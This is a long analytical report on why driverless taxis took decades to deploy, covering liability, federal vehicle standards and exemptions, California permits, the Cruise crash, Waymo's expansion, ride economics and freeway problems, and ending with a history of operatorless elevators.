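Liability probably slowed eyes-off driving in private cars, but it did not stop deployment. Its largest effect seems to have been on which products companies chose to build. Carmakers mostly sold driver assistance, which left the driver responsible, and Dickmanns gave unsettled liability as a reason for this as early as 2002. The companies that removed the driver mostly ran their own fleets, where the same business pays for safer driving and receives the savings. Companies also had other reasons for both choices. Fleets make it easier to limit where cars drive and to spread the high cost of sensors, and for most of this period no company had software that could safely drive alone in a city.

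A comparison between countries gives some support to the view that liability matters most when a company sells the car to someone else. One European researcher, whom Kalra and colleagues cite, judged in 2000 that product liability was a greater threat to driver-support systems in the United States than in Europe, because of American juries and high awards. Driverless taxis still opened to the public first in Arizona, which suggests that this threat was not decisive for them. Eyes-off private cars, however, arrived in Japan in 2021 and Germany in 2022, before Mercedes offered them in the United States. Japan and Germany had also been quicker to write rules allowing such cars, which may explain why they got them first.

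## Vehicle standards and permission to operate

A driverless car in the United States needs two kinds of legal permission. Federal law covers how a company may build a vehicle for sale, including its mirrors and brake pedal. State law covers whether the vehicle may run on public roads without a driver. A company can have one permission without the other. For example, an ordinary car with added sensors can meet every federal standard and still not be allowed to drive empty in Manhattan, while a vehicle with no steering wheel might be allowed on Austin's streets but violate federal law.

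### Standards written for a driver

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which date from the late 1960s. Many of them were written for vehicles with a human driver.

| Standard | What it requires | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | A display of the gear position | Someone needs to know which gear the car is in |
| 103 and 104 | Windshield defrosting and wiping | Someone looks through the windshield |
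| 110 | A tire label on the "driver's side" | The car has a driver's side |
| 111 | Mirrors and a rear view | Someone looks behind |
| 135 | Brakes worked by hand or foot | Someone presses a pedal |

Manufacturers certify that their new cars meet federal standards. The government does not approve the cars before they go on sale, but NHTSA investigates if it has doubts. The easiest way for a developer to comply is to leave the steering wheel and pedals in place. According to the Congressional Research Service, most Level 4 services, including Waymo's, have done this. Federal design standards therefore cannot have delayed the first driverless taxis much, though they mattered to companies that wanted to remove the controls.

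Those companies can ask for a temporary exemption. Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) explains that the applicant must meet one of four legal grounds and that NHTSA must also find the exemption in the public interest. An exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA granted the first exemption for a driverless vehicle to Nuro's small delivery robot in February 2020. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) exempted the robot from only three provisions of the standard for low-speed vehicles.

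In February 2022, General Motors applied for an exemption for the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel that it was building for Cruise. It still had no answer in July 2024, when it shelved the vehicle, citing regulatory uncertainty and cost.

### What Zoox had to obtain

Zoox, which Amazon owns, makes a four-seat robotaxi with seats that face each other and no controls for a human driver. In 2022 it tried to avoid the exemption process by certifying that the vehicle met the standards. NHTSA inspected the vehicle and found "multiple noncompliances", according to InsideEVs. After a long dispute, Zoox dropped that claim. In August 2025 it received an exemption that allowed demonstrations but not paid rides, and applied for a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards.

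NHTSA's commercial exemption took effect on July 31, 2026, 11 months after Zoox applied for it. Zoox applied on the ground that the standards would prevent it from selling a car at least as safe overall as one that complied. About four years passed between certification and the commercial exemption, but regulation did not cause all of that delay. Zoox opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas only in September 2025, so for less than a year the lack of an exemption prevented a working public service from charging fares. The dispute may also have slowed the work before that.

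The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year has had little effect on Zoox so far. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) puts the fleet at 105 vehicles, about 4 percent of one year's allowance. But the cap makes it hard to justify a factory. At that rate, a company would need 400 years to build the million robotaxis that Elon Musk once promised for 2020.

Tesla is trying the approach that failed for Zoox. On September 3, 2026, it put its two-seat Cybercab into commercial service in Austin without an exemption, having certified that a car with no steering wheel or pedals meets all the standards. WardsAuto reports that there were about 1,000 Cybercabs. The next day, NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla had decided that some requirements do not apply to an automated car. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) suggests that Tesla may be counting on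 the government to change the rules before the disagreement has consequences. This is more likely to work than it was for Zoox in 2022, because NHTSA is now rewriting many of the relevant standards.

None of these standards covers how well the car drives. In its Zoox decision, NHTSA acknowledged that it has no performance requirements for software that replaces a driver and no authority to demand a higher level of driving safety when it considers an exemption. It can check that a car without a brake pedal stops as quickly as a car with one, but no standard specifies when the software should brake. NHTSA partly made up for this by attaching conditions to the exemption. Zoox must operate under authorizations that the agency can expand as the technology matures (NHTSA, 2026).

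Waymo has a good injury record, so Cathy Chase, president of a highway safety group, went too far when she told Axios that there was no evidence yet that automated vehicles are safe. But Waymo's record is not evidence about the safety of Zoox's or Tesla's vehicles, and no federal standard requires those companies to match it.

### New rules and stalled bills

NHTSA has been slow to revise its standards. By July 2026 it had finished only one rule for automated vehicles, a 2022 update to the standards on crash protection. A broader effort to remove regulatory barriers, begun in 2019, was still at the comment stage.

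Work on the standards sped up in 2025 and 2026. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's review, describes proposals to drop the requirements for gear displays, windshield wipers and defrosters in cars without manual controls, and to allow the tire label on the left side. A proposal in June would drop the brake pedal requirement but keep the same stopping distances. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* also lists planned changes to the standards for lighting, mirrors and other equipment, which may make individual exemptions unnecessary.

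The same announcement included $5 million for a three-year project to help develop the first performance standards for automated driving. In the last days of the Biden administration, NHTSA had proposed a voluntary program that would have let it review companies' driving systems, but it later withdrew the proposal. Industry comments suggested that few companies would join, and safety advocates thought a voluntary program was too weak. The government is therefore removing the old requirements faster than it is writing new ones for the software.

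Congress has done less to change the rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, which would set federal rules for automated cars and limit state ones, passed the House in 2017 but not the Senate. A new version advanced in committee in February 2026 by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, one of its two sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against it. Another bill would give NHTSA one year to decide on each exemption request. The decision on Zoox's application would just have met that deadline, but General Motors waited more than twice as long. By mid-July Congress had passed neither bill.

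### Approval before sale

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs a government certificate before it can sell a new model. This system, called type approval, makes the company wait at the start but gives it more certainty afterward. Since 2022, EU rules have allowed approval of fully automated vehicles in small series, generally up to 1,500 cars of one type a year.

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. The work took roughly ten years, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Countries with type approval can use the new Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses and trucks. A parallel text suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

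Under the UN rules, a company has to present a safety case, submit to an audit of how it manages safety, and keep monitoring its vehicles once they are on the road. The rules leave the design to the company, which avoids the kind of design choice that defeated the US automated highway program. But they do not set a single pass mark for driving, so two authorities could judge the same safety case differently.

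The United States voted for the rules, but they will have no legal force there unless NHTSA adopts them through its own process. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. That is more than six years after the first public driverless taxi service opened, so deployment did not require international rules.

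### California's two agencies

In California, two agencies grant permission to operate. The DMV decides whether a car may drive on public roads without a person in it. The California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates ride-hailing companies such as Uber, decides whether a company may carry the public and charge for it. The commission issues pilot permits, which allow only free rides, and deployment permits, which allow fares. Both types come in versions for cars with and without a safety driver.

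These are the main dates for Waymo in the San Francisco area.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | The DMV lets Waymo test without a driver, at first only in suburbs south of the city |
| November 2020 | The commission adopts rules that allow fares for driverless rides |
| March 2022 | Waymo starts driverless rides in San Francisco for its own staff |
| November 2022 | The commission allows free driverless rides for the public |
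| December 2022 | Waymo applies to charge for them |
| August 2023 | The commission approves |
| June 2024 | Waymo opens the San Francisco service to everyone |

The sequence took 68 months. For the first 41, Waymo had permission to test empty cars somewhere in California but was not running them in San Francisco, even for employees. The company's own readiness probably explains most of that delay. In September 2021 the DMV gave Waymo a permit for commercial service with safety drivers aboard and gave Cruise one for service without them. Waymo also had no way to charge fares before November 2020, which may have given it less reason to hurry.

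For the next 17 months, Waymo had driverless cars in the city but could not charge for rides. The commission twice postponed its vote on fares while San Francisco officials complained about robotaxis obstructing fire crews. In the last ten months, Waymo had all the permissions it needed but still kept a waiting list. Regulatory delay therefore accounts for at most a quarter of the 68 months, and probably less, because Waymo was still testing and enlarging its fleet while it waited.

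The wait was shorter in Los Angeles. *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) dates Waymo's launch there to October 2023, state approval of paid driverless service to March 2024, and the opening to all riders to November 2024. Waymo waited about five months after launch for approval to charge, then took about eight more to open the service to everyone.

Cities in California cannot license robotaxis, but they can challenge the use of lots where the cars park. In November 2025 Santa Monica's council declared the overnight operation of two Waymo charging lots a public nuisance, after neighbors complained about beeping and glare. Waymo and the city sued each other. A judge barred the overnight work in July 2026, and an appeals court put that order on hold in September.

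Federal clearance does not replace state permission either. The commission requires a 19-point inspection of passenger vehicles, and Zoox (2025) had to ask it not to check for equipment its robotaxi lacks. By late November 2026 Zoox was charging for rides in Las Vegas, but in San Francisco it still had only an early-rider program.

### The Cruise case

On August 10, 2023, the commission allowed Cruise, like Waymo, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire truck, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet in the city.

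On the night of October 2, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing Market Street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact. The taxi was designed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching almost eight miles per hour. Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have realized they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

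Few drivers could have avoided the first impact, so Cruise might have recovered if it had given an honest account of the crash. But when its staff met state, city and federal officials the next day, they did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. The DMV said it saw only the part before the car moved again, while Cruise said it had shown everything. The DMV received the full video ten days later, after hearing about the dragging from another agency.

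Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive the officials with the video. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports.

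The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

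California's suspension started this collapse but does not fully explain it. Arizona and Texas had not withdrawn their permission, so Cruise could legally have kept driverless cars running in Phoenix and Austin. It chose to stop, and when it returned to the road in 2024 it used safety drivers. Waymo worked under the same two California agencies and received approval to charge for rides in Los Angeles less than five months after Cruise's suspension. The companies differed largely in how much regulators trusted them, and a regulator cannot easily supervise a company whose crash reports it doubts.

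### Light rules and late service

If rules were the main cause of delay, driverless taxis should have appeared soon after states allowed them, and mostly in the states with the fewest requirements. Texas passed a law in 2017 that let driverless cars operate if they were insured, recorded data and could obey traffic law. The law also barred cities from adding their own rules. Arizona's governor set similarly light conditions by executive order in March 2018, when Waymo was already testing there without drivers. Florida passed a similar law in 2019.

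| State | Driverless cars allowed | First driverless taxi service | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | March 2018 | October 2020 (Waymo) | 2.6 years |
| California | April 2018 for testing, November 2020 for fares | June 2022 (Cruise) | 4.2 years from the first date |
| Texas | September 2017 | December 2022 (Cruise) | 5.3 years |
| Florida | July 2019 | January 2026 (Waymo) | 6.5 years |

Contrary to the prediction, easier permission did not reliably bring earlier service. California had the most demanding process of the four, but paid driverless taxis began there six months before any driverless taxi service opened in Texas, where they had been legal for almost five years. Even in Arizona, Waymo took more than two years after the governor's order to open its service, though nobody was refusing it permission.

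The four states are a small sample, and they are not independent, because two companies supplied all four first services between them. Both companies had their headquarters in the San Francisco area, which helps explain why California did so well. Light rules, wide streets and dry weather may all have influenced Waymo's decision to start in Phoenix. If Arizona had copied California's rules, Waymo could not have charged for driverless rides in October 2020, and the first service might have opened a year or two later, a significant delay but a small part of a lag of more than six decades.

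Strict rules matter more once a company has a working service to deploy. New York State requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, with an exception for approved tests. In 2025, New York City permitted Waymo to test up to eight cars, each with a specialist behind the wheel. In February 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City because it lacked support. Boston city councilors responded to Waymo's 2025 visit by proposing to require a human safety operator in every automated car.

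*DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a Washington, DC, bill, revised in November, that would limit each operator to 200 vehicles and let the city set how many cars each remote worker may handle. It would also give rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively. Much of the bill concerns jobs, so better safety figures alone might not win over opponents of robotaxis.

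Waymo already runs driverless cars in dense parts of San Francisco, so the law is probably now a larger obstacle than the software in much of New York, though this is less certain when it snows. But in 2015, a New York law as permissive as Texas's would have made almost no difference, because nobody had a driverless taxi service to offer.

### Germany, Britain and China

In July 2021 Germany became the first large country to pass a national law for regular Level 4 service. An operator needs approval for the vehicle and for the area where it will run, and must have a technical supervisor who can deactivate the car remotely. Despite this clear law, Germany still had no driverless taxi service open to the public at the end of 2025, and its best-known projects were carrying passengers with safety drivers aboard. The law's demanding approval requirements may have contributed to the delay.

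Britain legislated later, with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which also makes a licensed company answerable for how the car drives. The government expects the Act to take full effect in the second half of 2027, once detailed regulations are in place. In June 2025 it announced that a permit scheme for small pilots of taxi and bus services would start early, in spring 2026. Here the law may well have been holding companies back, because Waymo and the British developer Wayve both announced plans for London once the earlier start was expected.

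China has relied mainly on its cities to permit automated driving. In August 2022 Wuhan and Chongqing allowed the technology company Baidu to charge for rides with no human driver in the car, at first only in limited areas and during the day. Local officials can open a district quickly, but a permit from one city does not apply in another. National approval of private cars has been slower. The industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models only in December 2025, each for specified roads.

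## How driverless taxis entered service, 2017–2026

In October 2017 Waymo began running minivans with nobody in the driver's seat on public streets in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. At first an employee rode in the back. Chandler has wide roads and little rain, and Waymo had already driven there with safety drivers.

Waymo started charging for rides before it could offer them without a driver. In December 2018 it launched a paid service, Waymo One, for a few hundred people who had been trying its cars, but nearly every car still had a safety driver. On October 8, 2020 it opened driverless rides to the public in about 50 square miles of the Phoenix suburbs. Waymo took three years to get from its first driverless tests to a public driverless service, even in a place it had chosen because it was easy to drive in.

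The same steps now take much less time. Holt (2026), in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, reported on July 8 that Waymo would soon remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. On September 1, Waymo began offering rides to selected people in three of those cities. According to Prentzel (2026), in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*, the Denver riders were people who had downloaded the app, and Waymo planned to add more on a rolling basis. Six weeks later, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone could hail a ride in San Diego and Tampa.

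| Area | Driverless cars start | Open to anyone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | October 2017 | October 2020 | 36 months |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | June 2024 | 27 months |
| San Diego and Tampa | July 2026 or soon after | October 2026 | 3 months at most |

The comparison makes the newer cities look a little better than it should, because it leaves out the months of mapping and supervised tests that came first, and because regulators caused part of the delay in San Francisco. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that much of the early delay came from work Waymo had to do only once. Some cities have been slower. In Dallas, Waymo began with invited riders in February 2026 and didn't open the service to everyone until August, and Denver was not among the cities it opened to everyone in October.

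### Thirteen areas and half a million rides a week

Published counts of the cities Waymo serves differ. After the September launches, *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) gave 13 metropolitan areas, while *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gave 14 cities. In November, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) gave 15. The best figure is probably 13, because *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) attributed it to the company the same week. Some of the difference may come from counting neighboring cities separately.

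For weekly rides, Waymo and its parent company, Alphabet, have announced round numbers as they passed them.

| Announced | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | 200,000 |
| February 2026 | 400,000 |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 |

The last figure comes from a company statement in Popa (2026), *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, and covers trips on surface streets. To reach its target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026, Waymo would have to nearly double its rides in about six weeks. It will almost certainly miss the target, since the first doubling in the table took three months, the second six and the third twelve.

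Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet, but its safety recalls indicate the approximate number. A recall in the spring of 2026 covered 3,871 vehicles, and one in late November covered 4,488, according to Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Half a million rides a week is about 16 a day for each of those 4,488 vehicles. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, reports that Waymo is preparing to expand to another dozen American cities and ten other countries.

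### What made the service possible

Waymo limited where its cars had to drive. It could leave out difficult streets, bad weather and freeways until it was ready for them and still offer a service people would pay for, because many taxi trips are short and stay within one part of a city. A private buyer would have found a car restricted to 50 square miles of suburbs nearly useless. Waymo can also expand the service area a piece at a time. In one week of October 2026, it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), about five times the area in which the public service began.

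Before opening an area, Waymo uses cars with human drivers to map its lanes, curbs, crosswalks, signs and signals in detail. A driverless car later compares its sensor data with the stored map to find its position much more precisely than GPS can. The software also uses the map to work out where to look for traffic lights, much as Dickmanns's van predicted where the next piece of lane marking should appear. When Waymo announced plans for Germany in August 2026, it was about to begin with mapping and tests with specialist drivers, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). A stored map cannot show that a road crew closed a lane an hour ago, so the car also has to detect changes to the road.

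The sensors are expensive. The Jaguar that has made up most of the fleet carries 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars, which measure distance with laser light. If the sensors and computers add $50,000 to the price of a car that lasts five years, they cost about $27 a day, which is $1.71 a trip for a taxi that makes 16 trips a day and $13.70 a trip for a private owner who makes two. A taxi company can therefore afford equipment that a carmaker would struggle to sell, and it can use the extra sensors to make the driving easier to automate.

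Much of the software learns from examples. The teams in the 2007 Urban Challenge wrote most of their cars' driving rules by hand, which becomes unmanageable on streets full of pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo trains neural networks on recorded driving to recognize objects, to predict several paths that each road user might take, and to help choose the car's own path. Copying good drivers is not enough. In ChauffeurNet, a 2018 experiment, Waymo's researchers trained a network on 30 million examples of human driving, about 60 days' worth. It still handled complex situations badly, partly because good drivers rarely get into trouble, so they provide few examples of recovering from it. The researchers improved the network by adding artificial examples in which the car had drifted off course or was about to hit something.

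Remote assistants help with some situations the software cannot yet handle alone, such as a blocked street. The software only has to detect that it needs help and stop somewhere reasonably safe, which is easier than resolving the situation itself. Without remote assistance, someone would have to drive out to rescue each stuck car, and Waymo could not have opened the service until such cases were extremely rare.

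Finally, Waymo pays for nearly everything, so it does not have to wait for a highway department or a car buyer, but someone has to cover its losses for years. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Few companies could have kept funding it since 2009. Other companies are now trying to share the costs. *'They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues'* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Uber expects to commit more than $10 billion to automated vehicles built by its partners, and that by August it had them running in seven cities.

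### What a ride costs

California requires robotaxi companies to report more than they would probably choose to publish. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reviewed the figures for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo gave a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. If the weekly national total was slightly above half a million, California accounted for around 70 percent of it.

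Waymo's results for the whole quarter were less impressive. It drove 33.3 million miles in California, 18 percent more than in the previous quarter, but gave 4.08 million rides, 3 percent fewer. The cars carried no rider for 47.9 percent of those miles, up from 41.1 percent. The average ride was 4.25 miles, and the cars drove about 3.9 empty miles per ride.

Remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, about four times per 100 rides or once every 206 miles, which suggests that a car rarely has to stop and wait for a person. Brooks has written that people believe Waymo's cars get help every few miles. The California figure does not quite disprove this, because it may leave out questions that staff answer while a car keeps moving.

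A simple formula shows how these figures affect the cost of a ride:

cost per ride = c(p + e) + K/n + sh

Here c is the running cost per mile, p and e are the miles driven with and without a passenger, K is the daily cost of owning the car, n is the number of rides it gives a day, s is the number of remote-assistance stops per ride, and h is the cost of each stop. The distances and stop rate below come from California, but the prices are invented. They are 50 cents a mile for electricity, tires and repairs, $150,000 for a car and its sensors, which last five years, and $2.50 for five minutes of a remote assistant's time.

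| | 48% of miles empty, 16 rides a day | 25% empty, 16 rides a day | 48% empty, 24 rides a day | 25% empty, 24 rides a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $4.08 | $2.83 | $4.08 | $2.83 |
| Car and sensors | $5.14 | $5.14 | $3.42 | $3.42 |
| Remote assistance | $0.10 | $0.07 | $0.10 | $0.07 |
| Total per ride | $9.32 | $8.04 | $7.60 | $6.32 |

A human driver who earns $20 an hour and completes two rides an hour costs $10 a ride in wages alone. In this example, removing the driver saves far more than the sensors and remote staff cost. Even if each stop took 20 minutes, remote assistance would cost about 40 cents a ride. Brooks is right that remote staff use up some of the saving, but at the California rate they would use up only a small part.

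Empty miles cost about $1.95 a ride here. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have driven them because its fleet had grown faster than demand, because cars were preparing for new territory, or because the company was still recovering from a pause in freeway driving. If the fleet is too large, fewer rides per car could cost more than the empty miles. At 10 rides a day, the car and sensors would cost $8.22 a ride instead of $5.14.

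The example leaves out cleaning, charging depots, insurance, mapping and thousands of engineers. At half a million rides a week, the loss at the Alphabet division that includes Waymo comes to roughly $315 a ride. This figure is a poor measure of what one more ride costs, because the division includes other businesses and Waymo is spending heavily on future cities, but it shows that fares fall far short of covering the whole enterprise. The company can lose billions even if each ride earns more than it costs to run, so Waymo needs many more rides to spread out its fixed costs.

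### When the whole fleet asked at once

The average of four stops per 100 rides is useful for planning costs, but it can be a badly misleading guide to how many staff a company needs. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, so many cars sent requests about dark traffic signals at once that the staff fell behind.

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars shows how quickly this can happen. At an average of 10 miles per hour and California's rate of stops, the cars would normally make about 49 requests an hour. If each takes two minutes to answer, two people can handle them. Suppose a cautious company keeps ten on duty, enough to answer 300 requests an hour.

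During a power failure, each moving car in this fleet of 1,000 would reach 20 dark signals an hour and request confirmation at one in ten. The fleet would at first make 2,000 requests an hour, but the staff could handle only 300, so a queue would form. It would stop growing only when about 850 cars were standing still, because the other 150 would make 300 requests an hour. Most of the fleet would therefore be blocking the streets, even if the company had five times the staff it normally needed.

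Answering every request promptly would take 67 people, nearly all of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Fewer people would be needed if the cars requested confirmation less often. At one dark signal in a hundred, they would make 200 requests an hour, which ten people could handle. Waymo chose a similar remedy, saying after the outage that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. It had set up the confirmation requests as a precaution when the service was smaller, and they were sensible for a few dozen cars but had become a hazard with a large fleet.

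Driverless taxis can have a good safety record and still block fire engines, because crash statistics count collisions per mile and a stopped taxi may not cause any.

### Freeways and closed lanes

Waymo's cars drove on city streets for years before they carried the public on freeways. Dickmanns suggested the opposite order in 1986, when he ranked the Autobahn as the easiest place for a computer to drive. He was right that steering is easier there, but he assumed that a driver would be available. A driverless car that gets into difficulty needs somewhere safe to stop. At 25 miles per hour in a city, it can usually stop and request help. Stopping in a freeway lane risks a crash, and a car at 65 miles per hour has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy as it has at 25.

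Waymo started driverless freeway trips for its employees in January 2024 and opened them to the public in November 2025. Six months later it had to suspend them because its cars had driven into freeway construction zones, including on May 18, 2026. It recalled the software on its fleet and resumed freeway rides in late July.

The changes did not solve the problem. Popa reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or running driverless tests on California's freeways, calling its operations there an imminent hazard to public safety. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency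 vehicles.

Waymo, which had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas, then suspended them in its other markets too. It pointed out that the November incidents on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, but they had still created a danger, mainly to road workers on foot. By the end of the month it had filed a recall that cited 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. The filing had no final remedy, so Waymo kept its cars off freeways as an interim measure.

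Nearly two years of trips with employees had not prevented this, perhaps because a small fleet drives too few miles to show that a rare error will recur. Suppose a car wrongly enters a closed lane once in every 500,000 freeway miles. Twenty test cars that each drive 100 freeway miles a day would do this about once every eight months, and the engineers might take it for an isolated error. Two thousand taxis that each drive 20 freeway miles a day would do it every 12 or 13 days.

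The cars in a fleet also share mistakes, because they all run much the same software. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably get it right, but the three cars that entered the closure near Burlingame probably all made the same mistake. A fault that is rare on average can therefore put several cars among the same road crew on the same night.

Construction sites had already caused many of the interruptions on Dickmanns's drive to Denmark in 1995. Waymo's cars are far better than his at almost everything else. An attentive human driver has little trouble with a closed lane, but temporary layouts are hard for software because each one is different and contradicts the map. A company can also keep its cars out of dark or unfamiliar areas, but a crew can close a lane anywhere the cars operate.

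The freeway pause reduced Waymo's ridership less than it might have, since most of its trips do not need a freeway. In California, its weekly rides fell from about 315,000 in June to an average of 288,000 in July and August, then jumped in September after freeway service returned. Hubbard thinks the dip is consistent with the pause, but the average ride got longer over the same quarter, so the pause cannot be the whole explanation. The effect is probably greater for airport trips and in cities where useful destinations are far apart. Waymo had planned to start driverless tests on Dallas freeways. In August, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) described these tests as the final step before it carried riders on those freeways.

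### Tesla, Zoox, the Chinese companies and trucks

Waymo runs driverless service in many cities, and no other American company has gone as far. The others are easiest to compare by the last step each has taken.

| Operator | Latest step | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Driverless service in many cities | 13 areas, about 4,500 cars |
| Baidu | Driverless service in several Chinese cities | More than 250,000 rides a week in October 2025 |
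| Pony.ai | Driverless service in several Chinese cities | 961 vehicles in November 2025 |
| WeRide | Paid driverless rides in Abu Dhabi, from November 2025 | A small fleet |
| Tesla | Commercial service in Austin with no steering wheel in the car | About 1,000 Cybercabs in September 2026 |
| Zoox | Paid driverless rides in Las Vegas | 105 vehicles |
| Aurora | Paid driverless freight on a few Texas routes | A few trucks in 2025 |

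Tesla opened its Austin taxi service in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. It began removing these employees in January 2026 and added the Cybercab in September. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, without lidar, and the company hopes they can drive almost anywhere without a detailed map of each city. If this works, its cars will be much cheaper than Waymo's and it could expand much faster. In the unit-cost example, cutting the price of the car from $150,000 to $40,000 would save $3.77 a ride. But the cheaper car has to be about as safe as Waymo's, and nobody can check that without Tesla's driverless mileage. The number of vehicles is also weak evidence of service, because a company can build cars faster than it can put them safely on the road.

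Zoox has taken the opposite risk by designing an expensive vehicle from scratch. It has shown that the public can use its taxi, but it still has too few vehicles to have encountered many of the problems of running thousands.

The Chinese companies are the closest to Waymo in scale. Baidu's service, Apollo Go, was giving 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, as many as Waymo had reported that April. Pony.ai said in November 2025 that its newest cars were covering their costs in Guangzhou, counting only the expenses of running each car. The unit-cost example would lead us to expect this kind of result from cheaper vehicles, though Chinese fares and wages are also lower, so removing the driver saves less. WeRide and Baidu have also taken their cars to the Gulf, where governments have been keen to have them.

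Driverless trucks have a simpler business case than driverless taxis, because a truck can run for more hours than the law allows one driver to work, and its route hardly changes. Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which made the truck. Aurora said the observer was not needed to drive, but a truck with someone in that seat saves no wages. Kodiak, another developer, avoided public roads at first and supplied trucks that carry sand through the West Texas oilfields with nobody aboard.

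Freight companies also face the problem that led Waymo to stop using freeways, but unlike Waymo, they can't switch to surface streets. A loaded truck takes longer to stop than a car and does more damage if it enters a work zone. California didn't allow heavy automated trucks on its public roads until it changed its rules in 2026. The new rules require testing with a safety driver first, so a driverless freight service there is still some way off.

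## Whether other kinds of automation show the same lag

People remember automated driving as slow to arrive partly because they had so much time to write about the delay. Few people write about how long a capability took to deploy if it went into use soon after its first demonstration. Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays at the end of 1895, and doctors were using them on patients within two months, but discussions of how long technology takes to deploy seldom mention X-rays.

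This selection can make lags look much longer than they usually are. Suppose engineers demonstrate 100 new capabilities, of which 70 are in common use within two years, 20 take 30 years and 10 never catch on. The typical lag is two years or less, but a writer who collects only the cases that people argued about for decades will report a lag of 30 years.

Companies also choose examples that suit them. Waymo has published a list of automated technologies that people distrusted before they became mainstream. Every technology on the list succeeded, so it is no guide to how often distrust fades. Elevators, aircraft landing, machine translation, radiology and ChatGPT are not a random sample either, so they are more useful for testing explanations of the lag than for estimating its usual length.

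### Elevators without operators

In the usual account, the automatic elevator existed by about 1900 and the public took another 50 years to trust it. Henn (2015) gave this account on National Public Radio and reported that Google's designers were studying its lessons for their self-driving car.

The early automatic elevators could not have replaced an operator in a busy building. Push-button models appeared in the 1890s, in private houses and then in small apartment buildings, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. They answered one call at a time, so everyone else had to wait until the car was free. Passengers opened and closed the doors themselves, and the car stopped level with the floor only if it traveled slowly.

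In 1925 engineers at the manufacturer Otis applied for patents on an elevator system that stored calls, picked up everyone going in the same direction and coordinated several cars. According to the architectural historian Gray, the publicity campaign that followed promoted it partly as a way to save on wages, since running two elevators around the clock took four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year. But passengers still had to work the doors, and busy buildings typically did not use the version without an operator.

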